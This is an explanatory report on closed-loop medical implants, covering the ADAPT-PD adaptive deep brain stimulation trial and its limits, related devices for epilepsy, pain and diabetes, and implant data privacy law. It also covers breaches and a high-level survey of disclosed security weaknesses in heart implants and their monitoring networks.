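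Originally, a patient counted as a success if good on-time fell by no more than one standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary between patients. This rule allowed a larger loss when results were more scattered. *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, an early report by the trial's lead investigator, Bronte-Stewart, gave success rates under this rule of 92% for the single-threshold mode and 95% for the dual-threshold mode.

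During its review, the FDA found that the rule could make a false positive result more likely. A new, stricter rule allowed a loss of no more than two hours a day. Because the change came after the trial, the agency treated the results as descriptive and did not accept a formal statistical test.

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 35 | 40 |
| Success under the new rule | 79% | 91% |
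| Success if patients who rejected the mode count as failures | 64% | 79% |
| Average change in good on-time per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| Average change in "off" time per day | −0.7 hours | −1.6 hours |
| Patients with more good on-time | 13 | 22 |
| Patients with less good on-time | 16 | 13 |

Even the new rule is lenient, because a patient who lost an hour and 50 minutes a day would count as a success, although the agency considers a change of one hour a day clinically significant. The trial aimed for more than half of patients to succeed. If patients who rejected the single-threshold mode count as failures, the plausible range for its success rate extends down to 46%, below that goal. The dual-threshold mode still passes, with a lower bound of 63%.

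Koeglsperger and colleagues provide the counts of individual patients. In the single-threshold mode, more patients lost good on-time than gained it, but the average rose, so some of the gains must have been large. That rise is also compatible with no change. The dual-threshold result is stronger, but about a third of those patients had less good on-time than before. Average quality-of-life scores barely changed in either mode.

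Nobody yet knows how to tell which patients will do worse. The researchers found no clear differences by country, brain target or type of lead, but the trial was too small to rule them out. They did not analyse results by age, sex or ethnicity.

Adaptive stimulation also took time to get right. Up to the end of the baseline period, 4 of 85 patients had a side effect related to stimulation, compared with 39 of 70 during set-up. The most common side effects were worse Parkinson's symptoms and dyskinesia. In each later phase, about 28% of patients had at least one side effect related to stimulation. Most problems cleared up after staff reprogrammed the device or paused the adaptive mode. During the optional extension after the main follow-up, one patient had a fall and a spinal fracture, both of which the researchers classed as serious events related to the device.

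Earlier short studies had found that adaptive stimulation used about half to three-quarters less energy, but ADAPT-PD found average reductions of only 15% in the single-threshold mode and 13% in the dual-threshold mode. One reason may be that stimulation could not fall to zero, as it could in the earlier studies. Even so, the single-threshold mode shortened battery life by about 4% a year for a typical patient, partly because it has to sample the brain signal more often. The dual-threshold mode lengthened it by about 5%.

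### What incomplete blinding allows

Patients knew whether stimulation was adaptive or constant, but not which adaptive mode they were using. The comparison between the two adaptive modes was therefore partly blinded, and it found no significant difference in success rates. The more important comparison, between adaptive and constant stimulation, was not blinded or randomised. Only the order of the two adaptive modes was random, although the NIH BRAIN Initiative describes ADAPT-PD as a randomised trial. The subtitle of the main paper, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), calls the trial nonrandomized.

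As in the MONITOR-HF trial of pressure sensors, patients who knew they had the new treatment may have rated themselves more favourably. All patients also used constant stimulation first, so any change over time could look like an effect of the adaptive mode.

Extra attention from clinicians is another possible explanation, because they had up to two months to improve the adaptive settings while the constant settings stayed the same. Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that reprogramming a conventional stimulator often seems to bring a similar gain, although few studies have measured it. A fairer trial would give constant stimulation the same two months of adjustment, then switch patients between the two treatments without telling them or their assessors which was active.

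Medtronic's statements differ in emphasis. Its 2025 press release, *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)*, says the trial demonstrates the treatment's effectiveness, but mentions that the comparison was unblinded. Its 2026 summary, *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, acknowledges that the company cannot conclude that adaptive stimulation is superior. The FDA reached the same view and approved the feature as an option for carefully selected patients.

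### Why patients preferred a mode that measured worse

Medtronic also states in its summary that 98% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation after 30 days. This means that 44 of 45 patients chose to continue with it, but anyone who wanted constant stimulation had to leave the study. When patients were asked directly in a questionnaire, 67% preferred the single-threshold mode to their previous constant stimulation, and 21% preferred constant stimulation. For the dual-threshold mode, the figures were 70% and 10%. The rest had no preference.

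These are still clear majorities, but patients' preferences do not match their diaries. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation although it reduced their good on-time. Patients were almost as likely to choose a mode that had reduced their good on-time as one that had increased it.

The diaries may have missed something important to patients, who might accept 30 fewer good minutes a day if their symptoms became more predictable or their speech clearer. Common reasons patients gave for their preference included steadier symptoms (66%), better movement (63%) and help with side effects (45%).

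Some of the mismatch could also be error. Many diaries covered only a few days, so an unusually bad day could make a helpful mode look harmful. Patients may also have favoured the new treatment because they expected it to work. A movement sensor on the wrist did not resolve the mismatch, because its scores did not correlate with the trial's other measures. The researchers suggest that it may have missed small changes, or symptoms elsewhere in the body.

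This makes it difficult to choose a target for the controller. The device is set to keep beta within a range, doctors try to increase good on-time, and patients may care most about something else. A device can meet its beta target while a patient's tremor gets worse. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest using patients' own ratings alongside brain signals to judge the treatment and possibly to help control it. Ratings are slow and depend on the patient's effort, so they seem better suited to adjusting the limits every few weeks than to changing the current every minute.

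Researchers are also testing other signals. In a blinded study of four people, stimulation that followed faster gamma waves reduced the time they spent with their most bothersome symptoms. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that increases stimulation each time the opposite leg swings forward. In a double-blind comparison with constant stimulation, it reduced falls among five patients. Unlike ADAPT-PD, both studies were blinded, but they were far too small to show how well these approaches would work in ordinary care.

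### Problems in ordinary use

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account from Berlin of what goes wrong outside a large trial. The team programmed the dual-threshold mode in eight patients, who knew which treatment they were receiving. Patients needed an average of eight programming visits, and one needed 13. One patient, who had only minor symptoms to begin with, gave up because the extra visits were too much trouble. Average well-being improved, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the seven patients who completed programming. Six of the seven kept the adaptive mode.

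At the first follow-up visit, stimulation was stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres. One patient's thresholds came from a short recording in the clinic and were too high for daily life. Beta activity rarely reached the upper threshold, so stimulation stayed at its minimum while the patient still had symptoms. Busch and colleagues recommend setting thresholds from several days of recordings at home.

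Thresholds that work at first may later need changing. In three hemispheres, beta activity drifted up or down over several days, and staff had to adjust the thresholds again. Beta activity also falls during sleep, which lowers stimulation overnight. Some patients then had painful muscle contractions at night or stayed stiff for longer in the morning.

In one patient, walking caused a false rise in beta and increased the stimulation, much as in the worked example. Dyskinesia can have the same effect and may start a feedback loop in which the involuntary movements distort the recording, the device increases the current, and the extra current makes the movements worse. For the patient affected by walking, the team switched to the signal from the less affected side of the brain, lowered the upper limit, and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding. A longer wait has little effect on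 the dual-threshold mode because stimulation changes slowly anyway, but it would make the single-threshold mode too slow to catch bursts lasting about half a second.

Electrical signals from the heart can also contaminate the recording, as can pulses from a second stimulator. A Percept device may detect those pulses and respond to them as if they came from the brain, so under the FDA-approved instructions, clinicians should not use the adaptive mode in anyone with more than one implanted neurostimulator.

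### Epilepsy, chronic pain and diabetes

NeuroPace's RNS System, which the FDA approved for epilepsy in 2013, sits in the skull and records from electrodes near where a person's seizures begin. Doctors use these recordings to program the device to detect the patterns that come before or at the start of that person's seizures. When it detects such a pattern, it delivers a short burst of electrical pulses. It may do so hundreds of times a day, so most bursts respond to activity that would never have become a noticeable seizure.

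All 191 people in the main trial had the implant, but for three months only half received stimulation, and participants did not know which group they were in. Morrell (2011), in *Responsive cortical stimulation for the treatment of medically intractable partial epilepsy*, reports that seizures fell by 38% with stimulation and 17% without it. Because patients improved even without stimulation, the lack of blinding in ADAPT-PD matters. Morrell's trial did not compare responsive stimulation with constant stimulation, so it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from detecting the patterns. Fleeting and colleagues report that the brain's state at the time of stimulation affected patients' long-term results.

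Spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain have a simpler control problem. When a person coughs or bends, the spinal cord moves toward or away from the electrodes, so the same pulse can feel like a jolt or like nothing. Each pulse makes nerve fibres fire, and the electrodes can record that response. A closed-loop stimulator compares the response with a target and makes the next pulse weaker or stronger. The FDA approved the first such device, Saluda Medical's Evoke, in 2022.

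The Evoke trial gave 134 patients the same implant and randomly assigned them to have the feedback on or off. *Long-term safety and efficacy of closed-loop spinal cord stimulation to treat chronic back and leg pain (Evoke)* (Mekhail, Levy and colleagues, 2020) reports that after three months pain had at least halved in 82% of patients with feedback and 60% of those without. The trial was double-blind, so it tested the value of automatic adjustment much more directly than ADAPT-PD did. Saluda funded the trial, and patients rated their own pain, which is unavoidable in trials of this kind.

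With implanted glucose sensors, the treatment comes from a pump outside the body. Senseonics' Eversense 365 lies under the skin of the upper arm for up to a year, and a removable transmitter on the skin above it sends a reading every few minutes. If the sensor is paired with a compatible pump, software predicts the person's blood sugar and raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin.

The best evidence for automatic insulin delivery comes from sensors that people wear on the skin. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues followed 168 people. In the group given automatic control, the share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while it stayed at 59% in the comparison group. An implanted sensor should bring similar benefits if it is equally accurate, but that is an inference from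 worn sensors.

### How the same fault differs between devices

Delay matters most in diabetes because glucose in the fluid under the skin lags several minutes behind glucose in the blood, and injected insulin keeps working for hours. If a false high reading triggers too much insulin, the pump can only stop giving more, and the person may need to eat sugar to avoid losing consciousness. By contrast, a spinal stimulator can correct its next pulse within a fraction of a second, and a brain stimulator can undo a mistaken increase within minutes.

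A wrong signal is easier to detect in some conditions than in others. Someone who doubts a glucose reading can check it with a finger-prick test. No home test shows a person with Parkinson's what their beta activity should be. A spinal stimulator can keep the nerve response on target while the pain gets worse for another reason, but the patient will at least notice the pain. People with epilepsy may be unaware of some of their seizures, so they are less able to tell whether the device is missing any.

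Limits are a safeguard only if every setting within them is acceptable. In half of the Berlin patients, the clinicians first set the lower limit too low. They had tested it while levodopa was working, and stimulation at that level was too weak once the drug wore off. Narrower limits reduce this risk but also leave the device less room to adapt. The Berlin patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation ended with an average range of only 0.58 mA.

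### Patients' sense of control

People with adaptive brain stimulation can pause the adaptive mode with a handheld controller, which returns the current to a fixed level their clinician has chosen. Unlike someone with a defibrillator, they can stop the automatic treatment without going to hospital. During the set-up phase of ADAPT-PD, 25 patients had the adaptive mode paused at least once because of a side effect.

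The pause function helps only if patients suspect that the device is the problem. A woman who feels stiff after lunch may not know whether her medicine is late, her disease has progressed, or a false reading has changed her stimulation. To help find the cause, patients can mark when a symptom occurs, and the clinic can compare it with the beta and stimulation levels stored by the device. But the ordinary long-term record consists of ten-minute averages, which would hide a brief error.

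Interviews suggest that people react to such devices very differently. For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. Some felt more confident and more in control of their lives. Others felt distressed, or felt that they had lost control and were no longer themselves. The implant only gave advice, so the study cannot show how people feel about a device that changes their brain activity automatically.

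Klein, Goering and colleagues (2016) came closer to answering that question in *Brain-computer interface-based control of closed-loop brain stimulation*. They spoke to people who had received deep brain stimulation in trials for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Control over the device was one of four main themes, along with authenticity, effects on relationships, and meaningful consent. Participants had conventional stimulators, so they were mostly imagining what an automatic one would be like.

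ADAPT-PD measured satisfaction and preference, which are different from a sense of control. A patient can be satisfied with a device because it no longer demands attention. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that some patients may have preferred adaptive stimulation, despite worse diary results, because they felt more confident or in control. Researchers could test this by interviewing patients before and after the switch, including those who gave up during set-up.

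## Who holds the data from an implant, and what can it reveal?

Brain recordings from a stimulator help a clinic find out why a patient's symptoms got worse one afternoon, and recordings from a heart monitor help it diagnose a stroke patient. Patients usually can't see these personal records in full, although several organisations can. The records can also reveal things unrelated to the treatment.

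### Who receives the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data for the controller. Abbott's *myMerlinPulse App Privacy Notice* (2024) applies these terms to the company's heart implants. The clinic is the controller for medical care, and Abbott is its processor when it runs the monitoring network. But Abbott is also a controller when it uses the same data for product safety, product development or research. US law makes a similar distinction and calls a company that handles patient data for a clinic a "business associate."

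| Who receives data | Purpose | Usual legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Monitoring and treatment | Medical care |
| Maker, working for the clinic | Running the network, technical support | Contract with the clinic |
| Maker, for its own purposes | Safety checks, product development, research | Device-safety law, or consent for some research |
| Outside review service | Reading transmissions | Contract with the clinic |
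| Insurer or public payer | Paying for care, judging whether monitoring is worth paying for | Payment rules |
| Outside researchers | Medical studies | Consent, or removal of names and other identifiers |
| Police and courts | Investigations and trials | Warrant, court order or other legal demand |

Besides heart recordings, the device maker's server holds a profile of each patient. According to Abbott's *Merlin.net™ PCN Privacy Notice* (2023), this profile can include name, address, place of birth, medicines, hospital stays and diagnoses, along with the name and phone number of an emergency contact. For US patients it may also include race. Abbott generally deletes the profile 7 to 10 years after the last transmission, depending on the country. Its support staff in Sweden, Malaysia or the United States may view the records.

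Abbott promises never to sell personal information for commercial purposes, but a company that buys one of its product lines could receive the data. Abbott may also give insurers data without names, to show that monitoring works or to support payment. Medtronic's *Privacy notice for Neuromodulation and Pelvic Health therapies and related services*, which covers the company's US nerve and brain stimulators, also lists payers and research partners among the recipients.

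A US life insurer can ask an applicant to authorise the release of medical records, which may include reports from an implant. Errors in those reports could affect the application. Abbott states that it cannot correct readings once a device has uploaded them, so a false record of atrial fibrillation may stay on file even if the clinic has noted the mistake.

Removing names offers less protection than it seems to. Abbott treats "de-identify" and "pseudonymize" as the same thing, but they differ in law. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remain personal data because someone with the right key can link them back to a person, whereas US health privacy law no longer protects data that have been properly de-identified.

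Abbott's research data may include the device's serial number, the implant date, and the patient's age and place of residence. Anyone who also had the clinic's records could identify the patient from the serial number alone. The simpler of the two US methods for de-identifying data requires removing serial numbers and exact dates. A company that wanted to keep them would need an expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small.

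### What the recordings can reveal

Many heart implants contain a motion sensor, which pacemakers use to speed up the heart during exercise. Together with heart rate and breathing, its readings show roughly when a person goes to bed, gets up and exerts themselves. An employer or spouse with a few weeks of this data could tell that someone had worked nights or stayed in bed for days.

Heart implants don't track a person's location, but records of their connections can give clues to it. A bedside transmitter works only at close range, so a log of successful night-time transmissions also shows which nights the patient probably slept at home. Abbott warns that Android phones require permission for location services before an implant's app can connect by Bluetooth, and that Google then collects the phone's precise location. Abbott says it does not use this information.

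US investigators used the time a pacemaker lost its connection in early 2026, after a woman named Guthrie disappeared from her home. According to the sheriff's timeline, reported by Michigan Public (2026), a relative dropped her off at about 9:48 p.m., her doorbell camera disconnected at 1:47 a.m., and her pacemaker lost contact with its app at 2:28 a.m. She may have moved out of range of her phone at that time, but a flat phone battery or a Bluetooth fault would leave the same record. A lost connection also does not show where someone went.

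An implant can also help establish when someone died. A defibrillator may store the final rhythm and any shocks, which is how the London hospital discovered that patients had died without the treatment they needed. A pacemaker's records are harder to interpret, because the device can keep sending pulses after death. Investigators would have to look for when the heart stopped responding to the pulses or movement ended, and check that the device's clock was right.

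Brain implants can show whether a medicine is working. In someone with Parkinson's, beta waves strengthen as levodopa wears off, so a day's recording can suggest roughly when they took or missed a dose.

Mood is even harder to infer. Researchers have looked for signs of depression in recordings from experimental brain stimulators, but a heart implant provides only indirect clues, such as poor sleep and low activity. These can accompany depression, but also heart failure or a broken ankle. An insurer or employer that drew conclusions about mood from such data would often be wrong, and the patient might never find out.

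### The Ohio arson case

Police used data from an implant against its owner in a case that began in September 2016, when a fire caused nearly $400,000 in damage to Ross Compton's house in Middletown, Ohio. According to the Dayton Daily News article *Judge*, Compton told police he had been asleep when the fire started. He said he then packed some belongings, broke his bedroom window with a cane, threw the bags out and carried them to his car.

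Detectives thought his account did not match the evidence at the scene. They got a search warrant for all the data in his pacemaker, including his heart rate, how often the device had paced his heart, and his heart rhythms before, during and after the fire. A cardiologist who reviewed the data considered it "highly improbable" that a man with Compton's medical conditions could have moved so many things so quickly. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated arson and insurance fraud.

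His lawyer argued that the search was unreasonable and that it was unfair for the government to incriminate a person using the workings of his body. The prosecutor replied that police can already seize medical records and blood samples. Judge Charles Pater sided with the prosecution in July 2017 (Fire Law Blog, *Pacemaker Data Admissible in Ohio Arson Prosecution*, 2017). Pater reasoned that data are not especially private just because they come from a person's body. He called the matter "just not that big of a deal" and said there were other facts about his own body that he would rather keep private than his heartbeat.

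In 2019, new defense lawyers argued instead that doctor-patient confidentiality covered the data because hospital technicians had collected them for a physician's use, according to Journal-News' *Is using pacemaker data 'stealing personal information'?*. Prosecutors answered that police had used a warrant, as they would for a phone, and that the data had never been part of a confidential conversation. Pater again allowed the evidence.

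Compton appealed but died at 62 before the appeals court heard arguments, as Journal-News' *Prosecutor* reports. No jury considered the case. It shows that police can obtain pacemaker data with a warrant, but it does not settle whether the data is confidential, because a county trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts.

The medical inference also went untested at trial. Pacemakers usually store summaries and selected episodes instead of a continuous recording. In some patients the heart rate barely rises with effort because the heart's natural pacemaker is diseased, so a steady rate is weak evidence that they were resting. Defence lawyers in a future case could ask in how much detail the device recorded the rate, whether its motion sensor was on, and how the patient's heart normally responded to lifting a suitcase.

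Police may also be able to get an implant's data without the device itself. Abbott reserves the right to disclose data in response to government requests and court orders, and when it believes disclosure is necessary to investigate illegal activity, if the law permits.

### US health privacy law and its gaps

The main US law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its privacy rules cover health insurers, most healthcare providers and the business associates that handle data for them. A clinic may use a patient's data for treatment and payment without asking for separate permission. It may also disclose data to a device maker for safety purposes, and to police who have a warrant.

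HIPAA covers health data only when these organisations hold it. An implant maker is covered when it runs a network for a clinic, but often not when it keeps records for its own purposes. A maker that provides care itself may be covered directly. For example, Medtronic Diabetes' *Notice of Privacy Practices* applies HIPAA's term "protected health information" to data that patients' pumps and glucose monitors send through the company's software. MiniMed, which also makes diabetes devices, has separate policies for data under HIPAA and for "consumer health data" (MiniMed, 2026), a category that some states now regulate. Two identical glucose readings can therefore have different legal protection, depending on how they reached the company.

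HIPAA also does not protect the copy of a record that a patient sends to an ordinary phone app, and it gives patients no right to sue over a violation. But it protects records for 50 years after death, whereas the GDPR does not apply to the dead and leaves the matter to each country.

### State laws on neural data

Several US states have added specific protection for recordings of the nervous system. Four of these laws show how much the definitions differ.

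| State | In force since | Part of the nervous system | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Only data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes conclusions drawn from non-neural data |
| Montana | October 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes physical effects of nerve activity, such as breathing rate |
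| Connecticut | July 2026 | Brain and spinal cord only | Excludes other nerves |

The California, Montana and Connecticut definitions of neural data cover beta waves recorded by a brain stimulator, recordings from NeuroPace's epilepsy implant, and a spinal stimulator's measurements of how the spinal cord responds to each pulse. Colorado's law would cover these data only if someone used them for identification, which is not their purpose. Connecticut's definition would exclude recordings from a nerve in the arm or leg. A stimulator that sends pulses without recording anything produces no neural data.

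None of the four laws covers pacemakers, defibrillators, pressure sensors or glucose sensors, because these devices measure the heart, blood or tissue fluid. But heart rate can reveal stress or poor sleep, which many people would consider as private as a brain wave.

All four states exempt data that HIPAA protects, including the recordings in a clinic's files and the copies that a maker holds for the clinic. The laws are aimed mainly at consumer products such as brain-sensing headbands, but they could apply to implant data that a maker collects directly from patients for its own purposes, which HIPAA tends not to cover.

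### European law

Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR gives health data extra protection no matter which company holds them. To use health data, an organisation needs both a general legal basis and a specific justification, such as medical care, the safety of medical devices, scientific research or the patient's explicit consent. Patients can ask any controller for a copy of their data, normally free and within a month. They can also ask for a machine-readable file, but this right covers only data they have provided under consent or a contract, so a clinic that relies on its duty to provide care may not have to supply one.

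The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, could give patients more access to their data. It entitles the user of a connected product to the data the product generates, free of charge and, where technically feasible, continuously. The user can also have the data sent to another company. The Act's preamble lists medical and health devices among the products covered. Products placed on the market since September 12, 2026 must be designed to make their data accessible.

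The Act was not written mainly for implants, and it leaves unclear who counts as the user. It defines the user as someone who owns or has rights to use the product, or who receives a related service, which could mean the patient, the hospital that bought the device, or both. It covers raw and lightly processed data but not the results a company derives from them with its own complex algorithms. A patient might therefore be entitled to the chest impedance and heart rate data behind a HeartLogic alert but not to the score itself. Makers can also limit access to protect trade secrets, or where access could endanger the device's security and someone's health.

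The European Health Data Space is a separate regulation that came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules apply later. From March 2029, patients should be able to view a summary of their health record online, including a list of their implants but not a feed of the implants' readings. From the same date, holders of health data, including data that medical devices generate automatically, must make that data available for approved research. It may be used to train algorithms but not to set someone's insurance terms. Patients will be able to opt out of these uses without giving a reason.

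### Patients who want their own readings

Hugo Campos, an American with an implanted defibrillator, began campaigning for access to its data years before these European laws. His frequent arrhythmias were not life-threatening but made him dizzy or faint, and he hoped the data would help him find out what triggered them. He said in MIT Technology Review's *Getting Health Data from Inside Your Body* (2011) that device makers were reluctant to share the data, mostly for commercial reasons.

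Medtronic, which made his device, gave a different reason. David Steinhaus, a medical director there, told WKNO FM (2012) that the company accepted the principle and received few such requests. He said the difficulty was presenting highly technical data in a way that patients could interpret correctly and that would not cause them "a lot of angst."

Campos later obtained reports from his clinic, but he found them incomplete because each one covered only the changes since the last. He also still depended on the clinic to produce them. Medtronic's patient website at the time showed only the date of the next transmission, according to MobiHealthNews' *Twitter helps data liberation advocate Campos to a small victory*. Campos repeated his case in the White House's *Data liberación* (2015), arguing that the data are most useful to the person living with the condition.

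US patients now have a legal right to a copy of the records that a clinic or its business associate uses to make decisions about them, normally within 30 days. They can ask for an electronic copy, but they often get the implant maker's report, laid out for printing, because that is what the clinic has. They may not be able to get measurements that stay in the implant or that the maker keeps for its own purposes. Newer US rules against "information blocking" require prompt release of electronic records, but they apply to healthcare providers, data networks and developers of certified record software, so they usually don't cover implant makers.

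Campos and other campaigners also won an exemption from US copyright law in 2015. Regulators have since renewed and widened it, and it now lets patients bypass a device's technical locks to read their own data. It does not require makers to help them, and few people have the skills to do this alone.

Heart implant makers' apps still show patients little of their data. The app store description of Abbott's heart app lists information about the connection and battery, the history of transmissions, and notifications of significant changes in the device's performance, but not heart rhythms or episodes. By contrast, someone with an implanted glucose sensor sees a new reading every few minutes.

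### Would raw data help or mislead?

The contrast with glucose sensors is partly justified. A glucose reading is a single number that the person can act on by eating or taking insulin, but a suspected arrhythmia needs expert review. A stroke patient not yet diagnosed with atrial fibrillation would mostly see false alarms, and might phone the clinic each time or start taking aspirin without advice.

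But keeping data from patients doesn't prevent anxiety either. The Helsinki patients who repeatedly sent transmissions may have been looking for reassurance. The VIRTUES patients, who received messages about their devices, did no worse than those with standard care. Patients in the left atrial pressure study even adjusted their own medicine, but they did not have to interpret a raw signal.

Access to the data could also help catch mistakes. In Helsinki, a patient's own transmission showed a tachycardia that the defibrillator had missed. Patients who could match the time of an episode with what they were doing, as Campos wanted to, might notice a trigger that no clinic would look for.

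The evidence on both sides is indirect, but Steinhaus's objection is about how the data are presented. It supports labelling unreviewed detections clearly and explaining what they mean, but it is a weak reason to refuse the full file to someone who asks for it and understands the risk. Clinics could show every patient the reviewed findings and provide the rest on request. Researchers could then randomly assign some patients to see more of their data, and measure anxiety, extra calls and problems caught early.

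### The Medtronic breach of April 2026

Patients who never see their own data can still have it exposed. In its *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to patients filed with California's attorney general, Medtronic reports that an intruder had access to some of its corporate computer systems from April 13 to April 19, 2026. The access continued for four days after Medtronic noticed unusual activity on April 15.

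The letter lists names, contact details, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and "health-related information" as data that may have been involved. The company told Indiana's attorney general that 3,834,294 people were affected, according to Arghire's *Medtronic Data Breach Impacts 3.8 Million People*. About 12,054 people were affected in Rhode Island, according to the letter.

Some facts remain in dispute:

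- **The amount taken.** ShinyHunters, an extortion group, said it had stolen more than nine million records. One person can have several records, so this does not necessarily contradict Medtronic's count.
- **Whether the intruder copied patients' data.** Arghire describes the data as stolen. Medtronic's letter goes no further than "may have been impacted," and SC Media's *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack* (2026) considers it unclear whether the attackers took copies.
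- **Whether Medtronic paid.** The group removed the company from its website, which Arghire takes as a possible sign of a ransom. Medtronic has not mentioned any demand.
- **Whether HIPAA applies.** Soon after the attack, HIPAA Guide's *Medtronic Announces Cyberattack and Data Breach* found this unclear. The later letter does not settle it, because a maker can hold health information outside HIPAA.

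Nothing published so far shows that the intruder reached readings from implants. The letter does not list them, and Medtronic (2026) states that its product networks are separate from its corporate systems and that the devices still work safely. But the company has not defined "health-related information", so patients cannot rule out that it includes some readings.

Medtronic told patients that it held their data to send product updates and meet legal obligations, which suggests that the files were registration records. US rules require makers of certain implants, including pacemakers and defibrillators, to keep records that trace each device to a patient. These records must include the patient's Social Security number if it is available, which could explain why Medtronic had so many of these numbers. Patients may refuse to supply identifying details for tracing, but the maker might then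 be unable to reach them about a recall.

A California woman who had received a Medtronic heart monitor earlier in the year sued the company on April 30, before the letters went out. In *Marquardt v. Medtronic, Inc* (2026), she seeks compensation, credit monitoring and better security. Another device maker, Boston Scientific, discovered a breach on May 12 that exposed the data of more than 177,000 people (Arghire, 2026, *Boston Scientific Data Breach Exposes 177,000 People*).

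### Consent when refusal means losing monitoring

Abbott tells patients that its network is the only way for their clinic to monitor them remotely. Patients who decline to enrol or ask for their data to be deleted lose that monitoring. Medtronic warns people with its stimulators that they cannot use a service if they withhold data it needs.

Some of this data sharing is unavoidable, since a clinic cannot review a heart rhythm it never receives. Refusing it can delay the diagnosis of an arrhythmia by weeks, because the clinic must then rely on office visits alone. The patient also cannot switch to a company with better terms without another operation. Abbott may change its privacy notice while the implant is in the body, and a patient who rejects the new terms may have to give up remote monitoring.

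Consent is not a free choice when patients would lose care by refusing, so it may not be valid under the GDPR. It is more honest to rely on medical care and safety law as the legal grounds for processing the data that monitoring requires, and to ask for consent only where patients can refuse without losing care, such as for research.

Abbott partly follows this approach. It asks for separate research consent where the law requires it, and patients can withdraw that consent. However, Abbott lists "to research, develop and test medical devices" both as a purpose that needs consent and as one it considers a legal requirement, for which it asks no consent. A patient who withdraws research consent therefore cannot tell how much product development will continue to use their data.

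Either list seems broad enough to include training an algorithm. Medtronic's filter for false alerts was trained on heart recordings, and patients benefit when such a filter gives clinic staff more time for real problems. Many patients would probably agree to this use of their recordings if asked. But withdrawing consent has little effect on a finished product. Under Abbott's notice, withdrawal does not undo earlier lawful use. A company also cannot easily remove one person's recordings from a trained network.

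Asking everyone for permission could also make the software less accurate for older people, or for members of groups that distrust medical research, if they refuse more often and so contribute less training data. An opt-out system, like the one planned for the European Health Data Space, keeps more of these patients in the data, but it includes people who never noticed that they had a choice. Makers could reduce both problems by explaining algorithm training separately, in a sentence or two, at a routine visit after the patient has recovered from surgery.

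## Can an implant or its monitoring network be attacked?

An attacker could steal a patient's medical records and use them for fraud, or take control of an implanted defibrillator and block a needed shock or deliver an unnecessary one. Researchers have shown in laboratories that taking control of a defibrillator is possible, but no attacker is known to have injured a patient this way. The attacks that have disrupted device makers in 2026 hit company computer systems, not implants.

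### What an attacker could reach

An attacker could break into the implant's radio link, the clinic's programmer, the home transmitter or the maker's servers if the one they choose has a weakness they can exploit.

| Target | Could read | Could change | Could stop | Patients at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant's radio link | Stored recordings and personal details | Treatment settings | Treatment, including by draining the battery | One, at close range |
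| Clinic's programmer | Data from implants it checks | Settings of those implants | Check-ups and reprogramming | Everyone the clinic checks with it |
| Home transmitter | Data it relays | That data and, in one known case, the implant's settings | One patient's monitoring | Usually one |
| Maker's servers | Patient records and staff accounts | Alert settings, and detection settings of some insertable monitors | Monitoring across a whole network | Possibly millions |

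Staff normally reprogram pacemakers and defibrillators with the patient in a medical facility, so an intruder on the monitoring servers could not ordinarily change a patient's treatment. But some servers also send out software updates, and a malicious update could affect many patients. The FDA's current guidance to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), therefore recommends analysing how a single attack could harm many people.

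An attacker could also cause harm by forging data. The guidance uses the link between a glucose monitor and an automatic insulin pump as an example. A forged high reading on that link could make the pump deliver too much insulin, even if nobody had tampered with the pump.

In July 2025, Medtronic disclosed weaknesses in two models of its MyCareLink home monitor (Medtronic, 2025). An attacker could have used them to reach sensitive data or change how the monitor worked, but only by physically tampering with it. The company began sending out fixes in June 2025 and announced the last of them in May 2026. One of the weaknesses has a 2018 number in the public catalogue of security flaws, so it had probably been known for about seven years when Medtronic disclosed it.

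In the other case, which involved the servers, Medtronic took a test copy of its CareLink website to a security conference and invited outside researchers to attack it. They found four weaknesses that could have let an intruder identify users, work out valid passwords and view user information. Medtronic fixed them in December 2025 and reported that they affected only the non-medical part of the network (Medtronic, 2025). An advantage of fixing a server rather than an implant is that patients and clinics did not have to do anything.

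### The weaknesses found since 2008

In 2008, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues published *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, the first detailed study of an attack on an implant's radio link. In a laboratory, they showed that a programmable radio could read the patient's details from a Medtronic defibrillator, change its settings, switch off treatment and make it deliver a shock. Their equipment was within a few centimetres of the device, and they did not test longer distances. Some of today's home transmitters communicate with implants from two or three metres away, so distance may now offer less protection.

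The next major case began in August 2016, when the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims that heart implants from St. Jude Medical were easy to attack. The firm had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and MedSec, the security company that had found the weaknesses, stood to share in the profits. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. University of Michigan researchers also questioned part of the evidence, because the error messages that Muddy Waters presented as signs of a crash could appear when a working device was not connected to a heart.

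But St. Jude's equipment did have serious weaknesses. According to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026), the FDA reported in January 2017 that an intruder could use St. Jude's home transmitter to reach a patient's implant and change its programming, which could drain the battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. The company sent a fix to the transmitters automatically, and the FDA advised patients to keep them connected.

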